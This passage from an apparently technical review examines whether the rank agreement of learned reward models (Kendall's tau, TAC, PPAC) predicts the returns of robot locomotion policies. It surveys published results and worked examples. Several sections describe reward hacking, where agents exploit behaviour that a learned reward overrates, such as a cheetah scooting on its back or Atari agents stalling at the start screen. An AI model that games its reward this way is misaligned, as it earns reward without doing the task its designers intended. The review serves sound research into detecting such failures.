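| Distance-rank method | – | 0.989 | – | 0.884 |

The same method on the same robot gets noticeably different values in the two papers. On Hopper, D-REX is useless in one paper and moderately good in the other, while SSRR is better in one and clearly worse in the other. The papers used different demonstrations, and small differences in implementation may also have contributed. A correlation from one paper is therefore a poor guide to what another team would measure.

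Combining the training data with better episodes also widens the range of returns. Suppose a model ranked the 100 new episodes above 100 training trajectories but ordered each group at random. Its tau would be about 0.50. If the average returns of the two groups were four standard deviations apart, its Pearson correlation would be 0.80, close to SSRR's 0.822 on Hopper. The published coefficients therefore do not show whether the models correctly rank the better episodes against one another.

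The correlation coefficients also predicted little about the trained agents' returns. On HalfCheetah, the distance-rank method and SSRR differed by only 0.003 in correlation, but Li and colleagues report average policy returns of 4,956 for the distance-rank method and 1,991 for SSRR.

None of these papers gives a coefficient for the unseen, better trajectories alone. That is the number the third step needs.

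### Ranking a small part of a dataset

More recent work has tested the easier question of whether an order learned from a few trajectories extends to others of similar quality. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) applied T-REX to stored datasets of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d behaviour. They ranked some trajectories by built-in return, trained a reward model on them, used it to label every step in each dataset, and trained an agent on the labelled data without further use of the simulator.

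Ranking 5% of the trajectories worked about as well as ranking all of them. Averaged over the 12 locomotion datasets, agents trained on the learned rewards scored 80.3 with 5% ranked and 80.0 with 100%, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Agents trained on the built-in reward averaged 82.7. For Hopper, 5% was only 10 trajectories, or 45 pairs. The agents should have scored lower if the reward models had ordered the other 95% badly, so the result is indirect evidence that the models ordered those trajectories reasonably well too.

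An agent's good score is weak evidence that the learned reward is good, because the training algorithm also rewards the agent for copying actions in the dataset, and copying can produce a fairly good score even under a poor reward. Sestini and colleagues checked this by replacing the learned reward with random numbers or with a constant. Across the 12 datasets, the average score was 25 with the random reward and 36 with the constant reward, so the learned rewards clearly helped. On the expert Hopper data, however, the constant reward led to a score of 95, compared with 111 for the learned reward.

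That figure probably doesn't show the length effect, though it resembles it, because the constant appears to have been zero, which gives long and short episodes the same return. In Walker2d, where episodes also end at a fall, the constant reward led to a score of only 14 on expert data. This study has neither the positive constant nor the measure of rank agreement that a control for duration would need.

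Sestini and colleagues describe the learned reward as highly correlated with the built-in one, based on a plot. The Pearson values in their paper, which reach 0.99, compare the agent's predictions of future reward with the reward it was trained on. They don't measure whether the learned reward ranks trajectories in the same order as the environment does.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises two doubts about extrapolation. It argues that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before the agent starts training, so the agent may reach states that the demonstrations never covered. It also questions whether more noise always means worse behaviour in complex tasks. Both points are arguments about method rather than new measurements on locomotion.

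### Conditions under which the order breaks down

Some of these conditions have experimental support, while others rest only on calculation.

- **The trajectories have similar returns.** This follows from the arithmetic of correlation. The studies of extrapolation do not report agreement separately for the best trajectories, so the size of the effect in real reward models is unknown.
- **Episodes differ in length and the model's reward per step has the wrong zero point.** The Hopper calculations show how this reverses an order. The experimental evidence comes from Atari, where T-REX's Pong model favoured long games and D-REX's agents waited at the start screen.
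- **Episodes contain phases that the clips left out.** The sprinting cheetah illustrates the risk, but nobody appears to have compared one model's agreement on clips with its agreement on full episodes of the same robot.
- **One return is discounted and the other is not.** Calculation alone settles this case, and an experimenter can avoid it by using the same sum for both.
- **The training trajectories hardly show the behaviour that earns reward.** T-REX's weaker correlation on Ant fits this explanation, though the researchers did not test it.
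- **The training trajectories come from an unsuitable source.** D-REX's correlation on Hopper ranged from −0.02 to 0.88 with the same loss. This is the clearest experimental result of the six, even with training data included in the score.

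## Rank agreement and the return of the trained policy

The last step of the argument is that a policy trained on the reward model earns a high environment return. High rank agreement makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Few locomotion studies report both rank agreement and policy return for the same reward models, and those that do rarely compare the two.

### TAC scores beside policy returns

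Kharyal and colleagues report TAC and average return for five methods on three tasks. The table lists the methods in order of TAC and, in the same order, the average environment returns of their agents at the end of training. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the methods' rankings by TAC and by return. The taus were calculated for this report from the published averages, and each is based on only five methods.

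| Task | Methods, from lowest to highest TAC | Their policy returns, in the same order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | RbRL, PEBBLE, SURF, QPA, R4 | 77, 246, 367, 627, 737 | 1.0 |
| Humanoid-stand | RbRL, QPA, SURF, PEBBLE, R4 | 4.9, 6.0, 4.5, 30, 537 | 0.6 |
| Cheetah-run | RbRL, R4, QPA, SURF, PEBBLE | 111, 748, 502, 496, 464 | −0.2 |

On Walker-walk, the five methods rank in the same order by TAC and by return, which would happen by chance one time in 120. On Cheetah-run, RbRL comes last in both rankings, but the order of the other four methods is reversed. For example, PEBBLE has a higher TAC than R4 (0.88 versus 0.60) but a lower return (464 versus 748).

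Some of the methods' returns are too close to rank reliably. On Humanoid-stand, the order of the three methods that earned about 6 points or fewer means little, and counting them as tied gives a tau-b of 0.84. On Cheetah-run, the three preference methods earned between 464 and 502 points, with standard deviations above 100 between runs. Counting them as tied gives a tau-b of 0.12.

The exact match on Walker-walk is also uncertain. R4 averaged 737 and QPA 627 over five runs each, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. Kharyal and colleagues report p = 0.005 for the difference, but five runs with that much spread would give a p-value of about 0.4. Reaching 0.005 would require about 50 independent results per method, so the test probably treated several results from the same run as independent. If R4 and QPA swapped places, tau would be 0.8.

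The measure of return matters too. TAC used trajectories from all of training, so it may be fairer to compare it with the average return over training than with the final return. Ranking the methods by area under the learning curve gives taus of 1.0 on Walker-walk, 0.8 on Humanoid-stand and 0.0 on Cheetah-run. R4 still outperforms the preference methods on Cheetah-run under all these choices, although its TAC is clearly lower than theirs.

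### Possible reasons for the Cheetah-run result

R4's TAC may be low only because its model probably ranked its own agent's trajectories, many of which may have had similar returns.

The timing of the labels may also matter. R4 requested more of them early in training, and a single TAC score for all of training does not show when the model was accurate. A model that is accurate early can get the robot running, but if it becomes accurate only later, the agent may already have settled into a poor gait. Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because R4's schedule did not help the other methods.

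A third possibility is that R4's reward was easier to learn from. Two rewards can rank every episode identically by plain return even though only one gives an untrained policy steady guidance, and a TAC based on plain sums would not reflect the difference.

The published averages cannot separate these explanations. An experimenter could separate them by freezing each method's final reward model, using all five to rank the same trajectories, and training several new agents on each model.

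### How one overrated behaviour can decide the outcome

A rank agreement test measures how closely a reward model's ordering of a fixed set of trajectories matches their ordering by environment return. But a training algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest learned return, which may not resemble any trajectory in the test set.

Suppose a test set holds 100 cheetah trajectories with environment returns of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000. Model A's learned return equals the environment return for every trajectory, so its tau is 1.00. The set contains no trajectory in which the robot flips onto its back and scoots along by kicking. Scooting has an environment return of 155, but Model A gives it a learned return of 1,100. An agent that discovers scooting will prefer it to the fastest run and get an environment return of 155 instead of 1,000.

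Adding one scooting trajectory to the test set would barely change the score. The model would misorder 85 of the 5,050 pairs, the ones that compare scooting with a better trajectory, but its accuracy would still be 98.3% and its tau 0.97.

Model B orders the ten best trajectories correctly and places them above the other 90, which it orders at random. Its expected tau is only 0.19. But if it overrates nothing outside the test set, the fastest run has the highest learned return, and an agent that maximises the learned return gets an environment return of 1,000.

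Model B has a different problem. An untrained agent may never reach the fast run, because its early trajectories resemble the worst 90, which the learned reward does not rank reliably. Errors lower in the ranking can therefore keep the agent from reaching the behaviour it would favour at the end of training, which is determined by errors at the top.

Small errors can also mislead the agent if it has many behaviours to choose from. Suppose 1,000 gaits each have an environment return of 500 and another has a return of 600. A reward model with independent errors of standard deviation 50 would rank the best gait first only about one time in eight, because it would overrate some of the other 1,000 by chance. On a test set with returns spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the same model would have a tau of about 0.89. The wrong choice lowers the return by only 100 here, but errors can be much larger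 on behaviour unlike the training data.

Yu (2026) observed a related failure on simulated robots in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, which trains agents from comparisons of how trajectories continue from a given time step. In one variant, a network learned from these comparisons to predict how well each action would turn out, and its predictions alone guided the agent. The agent learned faster than with the other variants for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, while the network's pairwise accuracy stayed at about 0.67. Yu attributes the decline to the agent exploiting errors in the network's ratings of actions, which accuracy in comparing states does not measure. On HalfCheetah, this variant ended with a return of 798, compared with 2,196 for a variant that kept the observed comparisons and used a network only to correct for differences between states.

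One way to find overrated behaviour is to train an agent on the reward and collect feedback on what it does. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) take this approach in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. (Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.) They train a policy on a hand-written reward and ask for preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. A network then learns a correction to add to the reward.

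Raising the reward of the better trajectory or lowering that of the worse one can fix a misordered pair. Their loss favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward because they assume that most harmful errors are overestimates. They argue that correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour, and their method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The rewards were handwritten and the tasks were not locomotion, so the results do not show how often a model trained on ratings has only a few harmful errors.

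### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can order its test set correctly by relying on a feature that only correlates with the environment return. If every fast cheetah in the data also leans forward, and a steeper lean goes with a higher speed, a model based only on lean would order every pair correctly, including unseen pairs, as long as the test trajectories came from the same source as the training data. An agent could then earn a high learned return by leaning forward without running.

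Tien and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that policies performed poorly in several simulated tasks even though the reward models they were trained on had very low error on held-out preferences. Features irrelevant to the task, errors in the preferences and missing state information could all make the problem worse. Training pushed the policies towards states outside the reward model's training data, where learned rewards were high but true rewards were low.

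A larger test set from the same source would not reveal this error, because lean and speed would still occur together. The experimenter needs trajectories that have one without the other, such as those in which the robot leans without moving or runs upright.

### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

When feedback arrives during training, the reward model and the agent change together. A good final policy may then depend on the order in which the agent trained on successive versions of the reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner.

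On HalfCheetah, a program supplied preferences based on the built-in reward. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of feedback, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. When the samplers trained longer, they earned higher environment returns, but the relearners earned lower ones.

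McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips are the cause. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most of the compared clips had high returns. The reward model had few examples of the transition from poor movement to good, which a relearner has to make. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range of returns more evenly. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and they found no significant effect of the training budget in a small grid-like environment.

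They also did not measure rank agreement. Their result is still relevant, because a score computed on the sampler's later trajectories would give little information about the poor movements a new agent starts with.

In the small environment, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Samplers rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data from it and sometimes assigned high rewards to states there by accident. With a single-network reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the rewards of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so the problem did not show up in their returns.

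In the example with 1,001 gaits, the average of five models with independent errors would rank the best gait first about seven times in eight, compared with one in eight for a single model. Networks trained on the same labels tend to share some errors, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

Kharyal and colleagues ran a test of this kind for R4 in their experiments with fixed datasets, where they trained new agents on finished reward models. On HalfCheetah, R4's agents earned an average return of 3,638 and RbRL's earned 1,746, but with only five runs each, the difference is uncertain (p = 0.067). The training data for these reward models were balanced between poor and good movement. The returns in the table of five methods come from agents that learned alongside their reward models, and nobody has reported whether a new agent could learn from those models.

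### Higher agreement with worse policies

The clearest published case of rank agreement failing to predict policy returns comes from a task in which robots push three blocks into a target zone. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) wanted to train a robot with a reward learned from videos of robots of other shapes. They learned rewards from three robot shapes and tested them on a fourth.

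Several of the methods build on XIRL, which trains a network to represent each video frame as a point, so that frames showing similar progress lie close together. The reward rises as the current frame's point gets closer to the point for the finished task. The researchers measured Kendall's tau on 400 held-out trajectories and trained agents on each reward with five random seeds.

| Method | What it learned from | Tau | Trained agents |
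|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | 5,000 simulated preferences | 0.80 | Good |
| XIRL | Successful videos only | 0.78 | Best |
| XIRL on mixed data | Videos of varying quality | 0.61 | Failed completely |
| Goal classifier | Examples of finished and other states | 0.61 | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | Videos sorted into 18 quality classes | 0.52 | Nearly as good as X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | Rankings of three videos at a time | 0.44 | Conflicting descriptions |

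XIRL-Buckets had a lower tau than both the goal classifier and XIRL on mixed data, but its agents did much better than theirs. XTriplets is less useful as evidence because one passage of the paper describes its agents as about as poor as the goal classifier's and another describes them as far better. At the top of the table, X-RLHF had a slightly higher tau than XIRL, but its agents did worse.

The learned rewards may explain this. When trained on mixed data, XIRL treats the end of a video as progress towards success, even if the robot failed. Its reward rose sharply near the end of a failed trajectory, so an agent could earn a high reward without pushing any block into the zone. X-RLHF's reward jumped when blocks entered the zone, but it gave little guidance between these jumps and increased little after two blocks. Its agents learned to push in as many blocks as they could at once and did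 not go back for the rest.

The classes in XIRL-Buckets are simulated ordinal ratings, but the method compares videos only within a class and never uses the order of the classes, so a low tau is unsurprising. Sorting the videos still helped, because videos in the same class show similar amounts of progress and are easier to align.

XIRL's agents outperformed agents trained on the task's true reward, which has perfect rank agreement by definition. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, while XIRL's rises steadily as the robot makes progress. This supports the idea that a reward that is easier to learn from can train a better policy than one that ranks behavior more accurately. Ease of learning may matter less for running robots, whose built-in rewards already respond to speed at every step.

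Mattson and colleagues conclude that measures of agreement are not necessarily good indicators of policy performance, because a learned reward can be wrong in a small but critical part of the state space without much effect on the agreement score. Their results cover six methods on one task, so they show that agreement and performance can diverge but not how often this happens.

### Near-perfect accuracy on HalfCheetah and Hopper

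In one locomotion experiment, Yu trained a reward model on simulated judgements of which trajectory had the higher discounted environment return from a given step onward. Yu then trained an agent on the learned reward with PPO, a standard algorithm, and for reference also trained agents with PPO on the built-in reward.

| Robot | Reward model's accuracy | Return with the learned reward | Return with the built-in reward |
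|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 2,371 ± 690 | 4,488 ± 1,026 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1,827 ± 162 | 1,761 ± 302 |

(The returns are averages over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.)

On Hopper, the learned reward worked as well as the built-in one. On HalfCheetah, it led to about half the return of the built-in reward, even though its accuracy of 0.99 corresponds to a tau of 0.98 if there are no ties. Both agents used PPO, so the difference must come from the learned reward or from how it changed during training. Yu retrained the reward model after every policy update, so the reward kept changing while the agent trained.

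The learned reward may also have given the agent poor guidance from step to step, or overrated gaits missing from the comparisons. Yu does not test these explanations or say whether the accuracy was measured on comparisons held out from training.

Differences in episode length may have inflated the perfect score on Hopper, so HalfCheetah's score is more informative, and it is the one that failed to predict a high return.

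Lower accuracy did go with worse results in LunarLander, a task where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The reward model agreed with only 70% of the comparisons. Agents trained with it scored 205, while agents trained on the comparisons without a reward model scored 262. Together, the results suggest that accuracy is more useful for rejecting a poor reward model than for confirming a good one.

### What low error guarantees in theory

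Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. It concerns the size of the errors in a learned reward rather than rank agreement, and it uses two quantities:

error = average of |learned reward − true reward| / (range of the true reward)

regret = (best possible return − return of the policy) / (best possible return − worst possible return)

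The average runs over the state-action pairs in a data distribution. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

The positive half of the result assumes finitely many states and actions, and data that give every state-action pair some probability. Under these conditions, for any chosen limit on regret, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees that a policy optimal under that reward stays within the limit. However, the error may have to be extremely small. If a pair makes up one millionth of the data, the model can get its reward completely wrong and add only 0.000001 to the average error.

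The other half shows that no fixed error level rules out high regret for all data. For any error level ε, if a policy has high regret and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data, then some reward model with error below ε makes that policy optimal.

Suppose that scooting has a regret of 0.85 and that its state-action pairs make up 0.5% of the data. Suppose also that a reward model gives every step of scooting the highest reward possible in the task and is exactly right everywhere else. The model's error is at most 0.005, but scooting is optimal under it because no policy can earn more than the highest reward at every step.

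This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, but not that training on ratings is likely to produce it. Coverage is the condition that matters in practice, because a simulated robot has infinitely many states and a few hundred clips leave out most of its possible movements. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when the training algorithm penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, a common safeguard against exploiting a learned reward.

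If a learned reward and the environment's reward ranked all possible policies by expected return in the same order, they would have the same best policy. Experiments measure a much weaker kind of agreement, which is how similarly the two rewards rank a sample of trajectories from a few policies.

### Whether to rank trajectories or train a policy

McKinney and colleagues want researchers to train new agents on learned rewards more often. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) take the opposite position in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* and judge their learned rewards by TAC alone. Their method learns from preferences between imagined trajectories, described by features that a language model proposes. They tested it on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic.

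They give several reasons for preferring TAC. Training a policy in these simulators takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal one is intractable. A trained policy also tests only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, while TAC tests the order of all the trajectories. Finally, they aimed to produce a reward that matches the true one, and TAC measures that match directly.

The argument that TAC saves compute is much weaker for locomotion benchmarks. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, compared with 1,000 for HalfCheetah, and Yu ran all the experiments in that paper on a single machine without a GPU. The argument that TAC covers the whole ranking is stronger, because a new agent has to learn from the lower part. But the top of the ranking determines which behaviour the agent finally settles on, and a score that weights all pairs equally can hide an error there.

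Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the test trajectories are numerous and diverse. They used 500, collected at different stages of an agent's training on the true reward. That agent had no incentive to seek out behaviour that the learned reward overrates, so the test could easily miss it. This risk matters particularly here because the three tasks come from a benchmark designed to study reward hacking.

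Training a policy is an imperfect test too. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that it confuses the quality of the reward with the quality of the training. A good reward can look bad because of unsuitable settings or bad luck. For example, Yu's Hopper results would be a poor reason to reject the built-in reward. Agents trained on it with PPO earned a return of 1,761, while a method that only compared whole trajectories earned 2,564, although the wide margins of error overlap.

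Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by using the same algorithm to train several agents on each learned reward and several on the built-in reward. If both groups do badly, the algorithm is a likely cause. If only the agents trained on the learned reward do badly, the problem is probably that reward, which may rank behaviour wrongly or be hard to learn from. Comparing the agents' learned and environment returns helps distinguish these two cases. An agent with a very high learned return and a low environment return has found a behaviour that the learned reward overrates, while an agent with low values for both has failed to learn.

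### Ranking policies with PPAC

Wang and colleagues propose a test that ranks policies without training one on the learned reward. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, that begin in the same state. It assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy that is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from one worse policy. The calculation has four stages:

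1. A network learns from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action would be if the expert took over afterwards.
2. Another network copies the behaviour in the rejected trajectories, which gives the starting policy.
3. The method improves this policy step by step by making the actions that are valuable for the expert more probable. The result is a series of policies that should run from worst to best.
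4. For each starting state, the method runs every policy several times, ranks the policies by average learned return, and computes Spearman's correlation between this ranking and their order in the series. PPAC is the average of these correlations.

If the series has five policies and the learned reward swaps the best two, Spearman's correlation is 0.9. PPAC compares average returns, so it can detect a reward that orders individual trajectories well but prefers the wrong policy on average. It doesn't need the true reward, so it is also useful outside benchmarks.

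The weak point is the order of the series. An improvement step can lower a policy's true value, although Wang and colleagues state that every step raises it from every state. Suppose a robot can walk safely for 5 points or try to run, which earns 10 points with a correct step and loses 10 with a stumble. A beginner chooses each option half the time and takes the correct step in only 0.1% of its attempts to run, so it averages about −2.5. An expert never stumbles, so it earns 10 by running and only 5 by walking. One improvement step of moderate size raises the beginner's chance of trying to run to 73% but its chance of a correct step to only 5%, so its average falls to about −5.2.

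The policies would then be in the wrong order, and PPAC would penalise a reward model for ranking them correctly. Wang and colleagues report that true values rose consistently in their experiments, so the problem may be uncommon. On a locomotion benchmark, an experimenter can check the order with the built-in reward.

The assumptions fit ratings poorly, because clips rated "good" may come from many stages of training and need not be optimal. Like TAC, PPAC is also unlikely to cover scooting, because its policies move from the rejected behaviour towards the expert's.

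Adding trajectories from agents trained on the learned reward to the test set would address this, but not if the experimenter reports only an overall score. Including a scooting trajectory lowers Model A's tau only from 1.00 to 0.97, even though the model misranks all 85 pairs that compare the scooting trajectory with a better one. A separate score for those pairs would reveal the failure.
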